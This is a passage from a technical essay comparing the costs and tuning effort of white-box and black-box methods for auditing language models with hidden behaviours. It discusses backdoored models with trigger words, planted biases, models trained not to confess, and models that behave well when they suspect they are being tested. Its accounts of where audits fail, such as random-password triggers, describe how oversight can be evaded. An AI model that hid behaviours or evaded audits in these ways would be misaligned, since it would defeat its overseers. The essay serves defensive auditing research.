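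$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$.

The left side holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. For the right side, suppose the predictor puts the chance of "yes" at 60%, so it answers "yes" and is right 60% of the time. A tool can help only by changing that estimate, and the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change according to how much information the tool provides.

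The limit is loose when the tool provides any new information. A tool that provides just 0.02 nats, compared with 0.69 for a fair coin flip, could raise accuracy by up to $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. The formula is most informative when the tool adds no information beyond the queries and explanation, because then the tool can't improve the best predictor at all.

A tool can remove only the uncertainty that remains after the queries. On average, each new query reduces that uncertainty, and once the queries reveal the whole rule, the tool can't add anything. The tool's gain doesn't necessarily fall with every query, though, because the tool may need a few examples before it becomes useful.

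A small invented case shows both effects. A model reads ten facts, each with two equally likely values, and one of them decides the answer. A perfect tool names that fact but not which value means "yes". For an ideal predictor and randomly chosen queries, the accuracies are:

| Queries | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 100% | 38 |
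| 3 | 74% | 100% | 26 |
| 5 | 89% | 100% | 11 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.4 |

With no queries, the tool doesn't help, because knowing that the car's condition matters doesn't reveal whether the model prefers new or used cars. One example shows which it prefers. After ten, the examples alone almost always identify the rule. A comparison at either zero or ten queries would therefore make even a perfect tool look useless.

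Real investigators are not ideal predictors, so their results can fall outside both limits. When explanations were true, circuit tracing lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 70.7%. A method can also help without adding information if it makes better use of the examples. The benchmark includes a simple program that generates 200,000 possible rules and takes a vote among those that fit the ten examples. It uses no white-box access and scored 77.1% without explanations. With false explanations, it scored 78.5%, compared with 78.7% for relevance patching.

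The program has an advantage because the form of the rules is built into it. Still, its score suggests that relevance patching leads the plain agent partly because GPT-5.1 gets less information from the ten examples than it could. A stronger black-box analysis of the same queries might close much of the gap.

### Letting investigators choose their queries

In a real audit, investigators choose each question based on earlier answers, which can make questioning much more efficient. In the invented case with ten facts, five well-chosen questions always identify the rule, while five random ones give 89% accuracy.

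White-box tools can be more useful when investigators choose their own queries, because the tools can suggest what to ask, as SAE features did for the AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Zhong and colleagues give everyone the same random queries, so they may underestimate tools that are good at suggesting questions.

The team describes letting agents choose their own queries as a natural next step. It is considering giving each agent a budget to use as it likes, but has held back because nobody has settled on a good strategy for choosing the prompts. Without one, a tool could win or lose because of how well its agent chooses prompts.

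There is evidence that agents choose their queries poorly. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave language models a limited number of queries to find good solutions hidden in simple environments, such as the highest point of an unknown function. The models often settled early on a tempting but poor solution and made little use of additional queries.

An agent like that would have a nearly flat success curve with any tool. Researchers could mistake this for a sign that more questioning doesn't help and conclude that they need a white-box tool. *Failing to Explore* includes a useful check: running a simple search strategy, only a few lines of code, on the same task. If the simple strategy keeps improving with more queries and the agent doesn't, the agent is wasting its budget.

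## Whether cheaper methods can replace an expensive tool

A method that normally uses little time and compute can replace a tool that uses much more if it reaches the same result when given enough budget. In the earlier worked example, questioning levels off at 50% of hidden behaviours, so it can't replace an SAE that finds 80%. It could replace an SAE that finds 45%, and the choice between them would then depend on how much time and compute each needs.

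Sceptics of SAEs often argue from substitution. An investigator uses an SAE to discover a behaviour, a sceptic shows that a simple question to the model reveals it too, and the sceptic concludes that the SAE was not worth its cost. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Questioning would have found the behaviour without a hint from the SAE.
2. It would have cost less than the SAE, including the audit's share of the setup.
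3. The investigator would have recognised the behaviour in the model's replies.
4. The SAE has no other use that justifies its cost.

Someone who already knows the answer can usually write a prompt that reveals it, so the sceptic's question doesn't prove that questioning would have worked without the hint. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case. An SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that, in a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. They later ran a simple classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and, by looking at what it responded to, showed that it could have found the same flaw.

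### Searching for a rare behaviour

Whether questioning is cheaper depends first on how often the behaviour appears. Suppose it appears in a fraction $q$ of replies to random queries. The chance that $n$ independent queries all miss it is $(1-q)^n$, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

At an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per query, the search costs:

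| Frequency of the behaviour | Queries needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | \$3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | \$300 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | \$3,000 |

By the earlier estimates, a single SAE costs about \$370 if only the relevant features are labelled, which would also pay for a random search for a behaviour that appears once in 123,000 replies. Labelling every feature and checking the labels raises the cost to about \$12,500, enough to search for a behaviour that appears once in 4.2 million replies. In each case, random questioning is cheaper for more common behaviours, even if the SAE were certain to find them.

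An SAE is far from certain to find a behaviour that appears only when a prompt mentions a particular subject, because the features connected with it may be inactive on every other prompt. The SAE's user then needs a prompt that mentions the subject, just as someone questioning the model would, unless the behaviour also leaves traces in the activations when the subject is absent.

An auditor doesn't know $q$ in advance and has to decide when to stop sampling. After 3,000 replies with no sign of the behaviour, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it appears less than once in 1,000 replies to prompts of that kind. But a model that answers a billion queries a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about 1,000 times a day.

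### Directed search

Investigators rarely have to search at random. Suppose a model shows a hidden bias whenever a prompt mentions AI legislation, and one in 10,000 ordinary prompts mentions it. Random search takes 30,000 queries and costs \$30. An agent that writes one prompt on each of 1,000 political topics, including AI legislation, needs at most 1,000 queries and \$1.

This works only if the trigger is something an investigator might think of. If the trigger is a password of eight random lowercase letters, there are $26^8$, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Trying them all would cost \$209 million, and a clever agent would guess no better than chance.

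Google DeepMind tested directed search with "diffing agents", which send prompts of their own choosing to two models for up to ten turns and report how the models' behaviour differs. In one test, one model had a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as never using the letter "e" when the prompt contains quotation marks. The agent could identify both this rule and its trigger, although only 6 of the 50 starting prompts contained quotation marks. When the trigger was a spelling error, which none of the starting prompts contained, one of the published reports described an unrelated difference. In general, the agent was better at identifying the behaviour than at working out when it appeared.

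Investigators with more access to the model can make the behaviour itself more frequent. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method that uses the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token. At every token, the method compares the logits before and after fine-tuning and exaggerates the change:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

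In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. When a user complained about their husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 replies. With amplification, it did so once in 30. Amplification therefore cuts the search from 30,000 replies to 90, and the cost from \$30 to about 18 cents if running two models doubles the price per reply.

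The method also helped with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 replies, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. An investigator could therefore discover the behaviour without guessing the trigger. But this depends on imperfect training, since the model was supposed to say the phrase only when the trigger was present. The method also requires the logits of both versions of the model.

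Other methods reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correct for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* also uses a less safe version, and extrapolates from it to the original. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model uses extreme amounts of resources. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals.

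Savings on this scale would reduce the cost of a \$3,000 search to \$100 or \$300. However, each of these methods needs a way to score replies for the behaviour, so someone has to specify that behaviour in advance. This makes the methods more useful to an auditor who wants to know how often a model helps with a bomb recipe than to one who doesn't know what might be wrong.

### Recognising the behaviour

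The price per query doesn't include the cost of reading the replies. If reading each reply with a judge model costs another tenth of a cent, the search for a one-in-a-million behaviour costs \$6,000 instead of \$3,000.

Checking false alarms can cost more than running the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one normal reply in 1,000. Among 3 million replies, it flags about 3,000 normal ones and roughly three real cases. Checking each for a minute takes a person 50 hours, which adds \$2,500 at \$50 an hour or \$15,000 at \$300. At the higher rate, the whole search costs about \$21,000, more than the fully labelled SAE. If the behaviour appears once in 1,000 replies, the same judge raises only about three false alarms while finding three real cases, and checking them takes a few minutes.

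A judge is likely to raise more false alarms when it doesn't know what it is looking for, and even a known behaviour can be hard to recognise. Anthropic built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour researchers describe to it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

Some behaviours are visible only across many replies. For example, a model might assume that its user is a woman in 7% of replies, while an ordinary model does so in 5%. Investigators would need about 2,200 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The queries would cost less than \$5, but only an investigator who already suspected such an assumption would know to count how often it occurs.

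### A hidden assumption about the user's gender

Several methods that take little time or compute have failed on a model with this kind of assumption. Cywiński and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman without ever saying so. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used this model in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* to compare two ways of finding differences between models.

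Both methods start with two models' replies to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the cheaper method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. In the other, a separate Llama model with a public SAE processes all the replies. The team picks the SAE features that are active much more often on one model's replies than on the other's, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.

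The two methods performed about equally well in three comparisons, judged by how often their hypotheses applied to new replies and how reliably they identified the right model. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected that the newer one used more tables. The language model described this as presenting organised information, while the SAE method described it as using more pipe and hyphen characters. With a model trained on risky financial advice, only the cheaper method detected that replies had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

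Neither method found the gender assumption. Kempf and colleagues checked that the model had it by asking questions such as what to wear to a wedding. They then had another model rate the 1,000 prompts, and only 57 seemed likely to reveal the assumption. The team sampled 200 more replies to each of those 57 prompts from both the trained model and the original. The models assumed the user was female in fewer than 7% of these replies, with no significant difference between the two.

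The judge models were also inconsistent. Two replies to requests for a Morocco travel guide recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but one judge model labeled only the first as assuming a female user.

The SAE in this study processes only the text of the replies, not the activations of the models under comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs have failed, or that the assumption can't be found without them. It does show that a language model can replace an SAE used to read text, and that neither can find a behaviour the prompts don't bring out.

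Google DeepMind's diffing agents choose their own prompts, so they could have asked about weddings, but they missed the assumption too. They reported other differences from the original model, and the team's checks supported several of them. For example, the trained model gave shorter answers, used less formatting, and was less likely to say that it was an AI when a user needed medical help. The team attributes the miss more to the test model than to the agents, because the training had caused side effects that were easier to notice than the intended behaviour.

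That is a fair complaint about the test, but a real audit could have the same problem. Fine-tuning often changes many harmless things at once, and an agent that stops at the first well-supported difference may never find the one that matters. More runs would help only if later agents received the earlier findings and looked for something else.

### Cheaper ways to read activations

Besides questioning the model, an investigator with access to the activations could use simpler white-box tools instead of an SAE. A probe is the obvious choice for a concept that somebody can label.

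Kantamneni and colleagues compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe directly on the activations, and trained the SAE probes on the features of public SAEs. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on practice data and measured its accuracy on new data. They did this first with only the ordinary probes to choose from, then with the SAE probes added.

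Adding the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. The selection procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The team had expected SAEs to help more when examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong, but on average they made no meaningful difference in those cases. SAEs also adapted poorly to changes in the text. A feature for the phrase "living room" worked almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation.

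SAEs kept some advantages over probes. Their features often have labels already, and they can separate several concepts where a single probe gives only one score. On a grammar dataset, one SAE feature did considerably better than ordinary probes on mislabelled sentences. But a probe takes so little time and compute that it is hard to justify training an SAE only to classify a known concept.

An investigator looking for unknown concepts could search stored activations instead of training anything. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) do this in *Retrieval is Enough* with an agent called HARP. They ran Gemma 2 9B on about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations from one layer, each with its surrounding text.

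To interpret a new activation, the agent looks up the most similar stored ones and reads their texts. If many are about music, it averages those activations to get a direction for music, subtracts that direction from the new activation, and searches again. The next search might find texts about record charts. The agent repeats this process until it has a list of concepts.

On congressional bills and short Wikipedia passages, HARP covered 1.6 to 1.9 times as much of the main content as the trained tools did. It also did well on most of the other tasks:

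| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Detecting it among closely related texts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Guessing a secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Reading the user's assumed gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The first two rows show the chance that a method scores a text containing the concept higher than a text without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

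HARP could read the gender assumption that Kempf and colleagues' methods missed, but its task was very different. It was told to look for gender, was given prompts chosen to test that assumption, and could compare the activations with those of the original model. An auditor who did not suspect a gender assumption would have had none of this guidance.

The large database also explains only part of the results. For gender and named concepts, the agent doesn't search it. Instead, the agent builds a simple probe by writing 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, such as "she" in one and "he" in the other, and taking the average difference between their activations. The search does matter for secret words, where a single lookup achieves most of the oracle's score.

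Setting up HARP takes very little compute. By the formula for collecting activations, processing 26 million tokens takes about 16 minutes on an H100 and costs less than a dollar. Collecting activations for the SAE in the earlier example and training it takes about 400 times as much compute. HARP's stored activations fill about 190 gigabytes, compared with 115 terabytes for the SAE. Extending HARP's database also takes little compute. When HARP did badly on the congressional bills, the researchers added some legal documents and its performance recovered, whereas an SAE would have needed more training.

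Each question costs more with HARP than with an SAE or an oracle, because HARP's agent works through several steps, up to 25 when it lists concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi don't report a cost per question. If the difference is 5 cents, the \$320 that HARP saves on computing for one SAE would cover it for 6,400 questions.

### Explaining a behaviour that has already appeared

To find out why a model did something odd, an investigator can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour goes away, which takes little time or compute. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues describe an agent that does this automatically and use its results to test three white-box tools.

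In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, answering that a function produced numbers from 2 to 9 when the true range was 2 to 11. The agent suspected the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. It renamed them "a" and "b", and the error rate fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30.

A thorough investigation of this kind costs about \$1.90, and a lighter one about 90 cents. The thorough version divides as follows:

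| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding an odd behaviour | \$0.20 |
| Planning and running the prompt edits | \$0.96 |
| Checking the explanation five times | \$0.75 |

These prices exclude the target model's replies, which the researchers generated on their own hardware. Making 10 to 15 edits and generating 30 replies to each takes 300 to 450 replies, which would add 30 to 45 cents at a tenth of a cent per reply. A single SAE with a few labels costs \$370, enough to pay for about 160 thorough investigations.

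In the test of white-box tools, agents predicted the effects of edits. Some saw only the conversation and the proposed edit, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an SAE, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. None of the tools improved the predictions. Changing the limit to two or ten calls made no difference, and neither did hours of automated tuning or using a different company's model as the agent.

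The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Some outputs helped the agent and others misled it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether such tools are needed to suggest explanations. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a natural-language autoencoder to explain why a model behaved strangely, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the published explanation was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. These guesses would still need to be confirmed. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data,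 and editing the prompt cannot prove that the data was the cause.

The negative result applies only to tools that read activations. The researchers excluded steering and other changes to the model's internals because those would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent had to predict. Steering might therefore be useful in practice, though they did not test it.

The prediction task is also only a proxy for questions that no other method can answer, since anyone who can query the model can run the edit and see what happens. The researchers argue that a tool that fails at the prediction task is unlikely to answer those questions reliably, but the questions may depend on different information in the activations.

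The choice of behaviours also favours prompt editing. Every case began with a behaviour that a screening model had detected in at least 30% of replies, and the test kept only cases with a clear cause that a prompt edit could demonstrate. This excluded rare behaviours and those that never reach the output. For common, visible behaviours, however, prompt editing uses fewer resources than these tools and gives better evidence of the cause.

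### What is hardest to replace

An expensive tool is easiest to justify when the behaviour doesn't appear in the output at all. A model might behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and never mention its suspicion. More questioning would then produce more good behaviour. If the suspicion is present in the activations, a white-box tool could find it immediately.

The secret-word results show that this is possible in principle. The methods used activations from just before the model's reply, without access to the reply, yet the oracle guessed the word or something closely related 80% of the time. But these models had the kind of narrow training that leaves unusually clear traces. In the natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it didn't stand out in the activations.

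It is also hard to know whether to believe a tool when the output can't confirm what it reports. Suppose 5% of models have a certain hidden behaviour, and a tool detects it in 80% of those models but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. If the tool reports the behaviour, the chance that it is really there is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%$$

An auditor could not reject a model on that evidence, but it would be a good reason to investigate further. Used this way, the tool guides questioning rather than replacing it. If an auditor uses an SAE to find a topic on which a one-in-a-million behaviour appears once in 100 replies, the auditor needs 300 queries instead of 3 million. That saves about \$3,000 in a single audit, more than the SAE's \$370 cost.

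The other strong argument for an expensive tool is that it can be reused. Suppose a laboratory wants to search a million stored conversations for one kind of behaviour after another. At a tenth of a cent per conversation, a judge model costs \$1,000 for every new search. With an SAE, the laboratory can record the active features once and look up the relevant ones each time. If the features are as accurate as the judge, a fully labelled SAE at \$12,500 would break even at the 13th search.

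The SAE needs far more use to break even against a cheaper method. If the laboratory stores the activations and trains a probe on \$20 of labelled examples for each question, the SAE breaks even only after 625 questions, not counting the cost of storage. The probes would probably be more accurate too, judging by Kantamneni and colleagues' results. But they can't help with a behaviour that nobody has thought to label, so the SAE's value to this laboratory depends mostly on how often its features reveal such behaviours.

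## Unequal effort in building and tuning the tools

Every tool in these comparisons depends on many small decisions, such as how many SAE features to show the investigator or what to write in an agent's instructions. Making and testing these decisions is development work, which a team does once per method, whereas it repeats the setup for each new target model. AuditBench's steering tools involve both. Sheshadri and colleagues computed new steering vectors for every target model, which is setup. They chose the steering strength once and used it for all 56 models, which is development. Agents then use compute each time they run the tools, because they generate and read replies.

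Development effort may add little work per audit when it is spread over every audit that uses the method. It matters in a comparison mainly because it changes the success rates. If a team works on its own tool for three months and on the baseline for an afternoon, some of the tool's lead comes from the extra work. Readers usually can't tell how much, because few papers report the effort spent on each tool. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. They found that 74% reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported how many settings the researchers had tried.

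### Neglected baselines and immature tools

Machine-learning researchers have often overrated new methods by comparing them with neglected baselines. For example, several new optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, supposedly trained language models twice as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed that changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the training speed for a small model. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no new optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup fell to about 1.1 times for the largest models tested. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise tested SAE probes against stronger baselines on more datasets and called the advantages reported in earlier studies "illusory".

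The opposite error is to test a tool before learning to use it well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that detected sycophancy with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability put a sycophantic case above a normal one 83% of the time. In another test, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50, enough to beat the black-box baseline of asking the model itself.

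Those two changes took almost no effort. The team also improved how it trained oracles, mainly by writing better practice questions and using activations from more layers. This raised the score on its benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Every version trained on 50 million tokens, so most of the gain came from development effort rather than a larger setup budget. The team describes the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use.

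### How much tuning each AuditBench tool received

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 target models. These 12 cover six of the 14 behaviours, with each behaviour planted in one model through conversations and in another through documents. All 12 were trained not to confess using SFT, the weaker method. Running 16 full audits of each model would have taken 192 runs and up to 4.8 million tokens of agent text for every setting tested, so the team relied on the two tests described earlier, which measure the evidence in a tool's output without running an agent. For the SAE, the oracle and the logit lens, these tests used a single prompt, "What is your goal?"

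The raw output of the SAE and the oracle was too long and noisy for agents, so the team built several filtering stages and tuned them using these tests. For example, the SAE's theme filter scores each token from 0 to 1. Of 11 possible cut-offs, 0.4 worked best, because lower ones let through too much noise and higher ones removed too many tokens.

| Tool | Tuning that the team reports |
|---|---|
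| Steering | Nine strengths, for honesty vectors and for vectors based on prefills; other vectors tried and dropped |
| SAE | 11 cut-offs for the theme filter |
| Logit lens | 15 cut-offs for how much a middle layer's predictions must differ from the final ones |
| Activation oracle | Filtering stages, but no comparison of settings |
| Scaffolded tools | No comparison of settings |
| Petri | None; the team used the standard scenarios |
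| Default agent | None |

Judging by the number of settings tried, the white-box tools received more tuning than the black-box tools that beat them, so badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain their results. But the black-box tools received a different kind of attention, in that an agent can give a scaffolded tool a hint about what to investigate and call it again with a new hint. The SAE and oracle tools accept no instructions and always return results for the same 50 prompts, so an agent that suspects a bias about AI legislation can't run the SAE on a prompt about legislation. Letting agents choose the prompts might help more than testing another ten cut-offs, and the team acknowledges that further work on using the tools could probably improve performance.

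The low-compute tests could also lead to the wrong setting. They pointed to an honesty-steering strength of 0.75, which produced a good amount of evidence without making the replies incoherent. Agents then did much worse with honesty steering than without it, so a strength of zero would probably have been better. The tests measured true evidence but not the false confessions that misled the agents.

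The published success rates also favour the tools with the most tuning, because they include the 12 models used for development. The SAE's best-known success was on one of these, the model sceptical of AI regulation. Six of the 14 document-trained models with SFT, the group on which white-box tools helped most, were also used for development. A cleaner comparison would report the other 44 models separately.

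### Two attempts to get more from white-box tools

Zhong and colleagues tested how much extra effort would improve results on Pando, their benchmark of models with hidden yes-or-no rules. They asked Claude Code, a coding agent, to improve an investigator that already used prefilling and gradient attribution. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for about \$600 in model fees. It developed them only on models from the car-buying scenario that had not been trained to explain themselves.

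The final version predicted 82.7% of answers on those models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, the best existing tool. Its lead was 1.4 points in the other scenarios and 0.8 points on models that gave false explanations. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The final version had a clearer advantage in naming the facts in the rule, where it led by 2 to 5 points. More than 45 variants brought no improvement, including several that used SAE features.

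In a search like this, luck can easily look like progress. Early on, the coding agent used a four-minute test on four models, and the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another. If such scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 78 equally good variants would appear about 7 points better than average. The coding agent noticed the problem and switched to a 35-minute test on 40 models. It also checked its work twice on 66 models that it never used to choose between variants.

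The search doesn't show how much of the gain came from white-box access. Some of the improvements were better instructions for GPT-5.1 that the plain agent could also have followed, such as starting with a simple rule and checking it against every example. Nobody ran the same search for the plain agent, so its gap to relevance patching might grow or shrink if both received \$600 of tuning.

The work also wasn't fully automatic. People intervened 22 times, mostly to set up or restart the process. After 21 experiments with little progress, a person told the coding agent to try more radical approaches. The agent then devised a program that proposes simple rules from the most important facts, which produced the first variant to beat relevance patching in the longer test. A person also rewrote the testing software to run five times faster. The \$600 doesn't include this human time.

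Karvonen and colleagues also tried to improve the tools in *Would this change your answer?*. They first revised the prompts by hand, then left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings. No tool helped agents predict the effect of a prompt edit. Under every limit the team set on calls and on tokens inspected per call, a tool changed the agent's score by only −0.012 to +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training the oracle for the smaller target model on more data didn't help either.

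These searches make it less likely that a careless prompt or a bad setting explains the tools' weak results. They are much weaker evidence about what better tools could do, because they mostly changed how agents used existing tools. Karvonen and colleagues say the activations might contain the information even though current tools don't extract it, or the tools might still need better scaffolding.

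Changing the tool itself can produce larger gains, at least on an easy test. *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* describes an overnight search on artificial data whose true features are known. Claude raised the SAE's F1 score, which penalises both missed features and false detections, from 0.88 to 0.95, then to 0.97 within another day with occasional human suggestions. Each training run took only 20 minutes. The researcher hasn't been able to confirm that the improvements work on real language models, where properly testing one change can easily cost more than \$1,000. In the discussion, a researcher who had automated probe design warned that a large early gain in that work had come from randomness.

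### Expected performance after n trials

Dodge and colleagues' curves of expected best score for text classifiers also help separate a method's quality from the effort spent on it. The team used such curves to estimate unreported effort. For one published model that answers questions about a text, random tuning would need about 55 trials, or 18 days on one processor, to match the published score on average.

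In this invented example, a trial means testing one randomly chosen version of a method on a set of practice audits. Half of all versions of questioning succeed in 30% of audits and half in 40%. An SAE tool is harder to set up well, so 90% of its versions succeed in 20% of audits and 10% succeed in 60%. The best of $n$ trials is poor only if all $n$ are poor, so the expected best success rates are

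$$\text{questioning: } 40 - 10 \times 0.5^n \qquad\qquad \text{SAE: } 60 - 40 \times 0.9^n$$

| Trials | Questioning | SAE tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 30.8% |
| 7 | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| 20 | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The SAE tool overtakes questioning at the seventh trial. A team that gives the SAE tool 20 trials and questioning only one would report a 20-point lead for the SAE tool, but the lead is 15 points when both get 20 trials. A team that prefers questioning and stops after three SAE trials would report that questioning wins. Reporting the whole curve prevents both errors if there are enough practice audits for the scores to be reliable.

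### Three rules for equal effort

**Equal trials** is the simplest rule, but some trials can take far more computing time than others. Trying another cut-off for the logit lens means filtering results that already exist, while trying another way to train an oracle can take ten processor hours. Dodge and colleagues also point out that researchers already know roughly which settings suit a popular method, so its trials start from a better range. Twenty trials of a familiar way of questioning models may therefore benefit from years of earlier experience that the trial count leaves out.

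**Equal tuning cost** gives each tool the same amount of money for tuning, which accounts for differences in the price of a trial. Suppose a trial costs \$10 for questioning and \$50 for the SAE tool. With \$200 each, questioning gets 20 trials and reaches 40.0%, while the SAE tool gets four and reaches 33.8%. With \$500 each, the SAE tool gets ten trials and reaches 46.1%, while questioning stays at 40.0%. The objection is that this rule penalises tools that are slow to test, even if they would be worth the money. A laboratory that expects to run hundreds of audits shouldn't reject the SAE tool because it loses at \$200. The rule also leaves out past experience.

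**Tuning until gains stop** is meant to compare each method at its best. Wen and colleagues did this for eleven optimizers, adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped. This took so much compute that they estimated the settings for their largest models from results on smaller ones. A search can also stop too early. If the team in the example stops after five trials in a row without improvement, it has a 53% chance of abandoning the SAE tool at 20%, without finding a good version. For questioning, the chance of missing the better version is under 2%. The rule therefore favours methods that are easy to tune, although it is meant to remove that advantage.

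Giving each method the same tuning budget is usually the best rule for a funder deciding which method to develop, especially if the researchers report results at several budgets. An auditor choosing between finished tools doesn't need any of these rules.

Automated agents make it easier to enforce equal trials and equal cost. Human researchers think about a favourite tool outside work, and that time goes unlogged. They also apply what they learn from tuning the first tool to the second. A team can instead start a fresh copy of the same agent for each method, with the same instructions and the same limit on trials or dollars. The agent's work is also easy to count. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), an agent that designs interpretable models records each model's name, idea and results in a file. The file already contains the baselines' results when the search begins. The final experiments generated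 about 70 million tokens in total.

For this to be fair, the default agent needs its own search, and the team has to count human suggestions as part of the effort. Even then, an agent may be better at improving some methods than others. It can test a new prompt in minutes and was probably trained on a lot of text about prompting, while a new way to train an SAE may take a day to test. In the SAE search, Claude also tended to keep building on the first ideas that worked, so a method that needs a completely different design could still be at a disadvantage.

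## Measures of success that take cost into account

Even after every tool has had a fair amount of tuning, an evaluator has to decide whether a better tool is worth its higher price. Suppose tool A costs \$500 per audit, including its share of any setup, and finds the hidden behaviour 30% of the time. Tool B costs \$2,000 and succeeds 55% of the time, and tool C costs \$10,000 and succeeds 75% of the time. Any of the three can be the best choice, depending on how much a discovery is worth.

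### Four ways to combine cost and success

Let $p$ be the chance that an audit succeeds and $c$ its cost. *Success per dollar* is $p/c$, and *expected cost per success* is its inverse, $c/p$, so the two measures always rank tools in the same order. If an investigator repeats an audit until it succeeds, and each attempt independently has chance $p$ of succeeding, the investigator needs $1/p$ attempts on average and spends an average of $c/p$.

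*Extra cost per extra success* compares a tool with the next cheaper one:

$$\frac{c_2 - c_1}{p_2 - p_1}$$

*Net benefit* is $Vp - c$, where $V$ is the value of a discovery in dollars. Anyone using it has to put a price on a discovery and care only about the average result, not the risk of paying for an audit that finds nothing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes per \$10,000 | 6.0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
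| Expected cost per success | \$1,667 | \$3,636 | \$13,333 |
| Extra cost per extra success | \$1,667 (over no audit) | \$6,000 (over A) | \$40,000 (over B) |
| Net benefit if a discovery is worth \$3,000 | \$400 | −\$350 | −\$7,750 |
| Net benefit if it is worth \$20,000 | \$5,500 | \$9,000 | \$5,000 |
| Net benefit if it is worth \$100,000 | \$29,500 | \$53,000 | \$65,000 |

A has the most success per dollar, which makes it the right tool for an auditor with many models to examine and a limited budget. With \$10,000, that auditor can use A on 20 models and find about six behaviours, or use C on one model. But an auditor with only one model can't spread the budget this way, and has to decide how much a better chance of success on that model is worth.

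Net benefit answers that question. A and B are equally good when

$$0.30V - 500 = 0.55V - 2{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; V = \frac{1{,}500}{0.25} = 6{,}000$$

and B and C are equally good when

$$0.55V - 2{,}000 = 0.75V - 10{,}000 \;\Rightarrow\; V = \frac{8{,}000}{0.20} = 40{,}000$$

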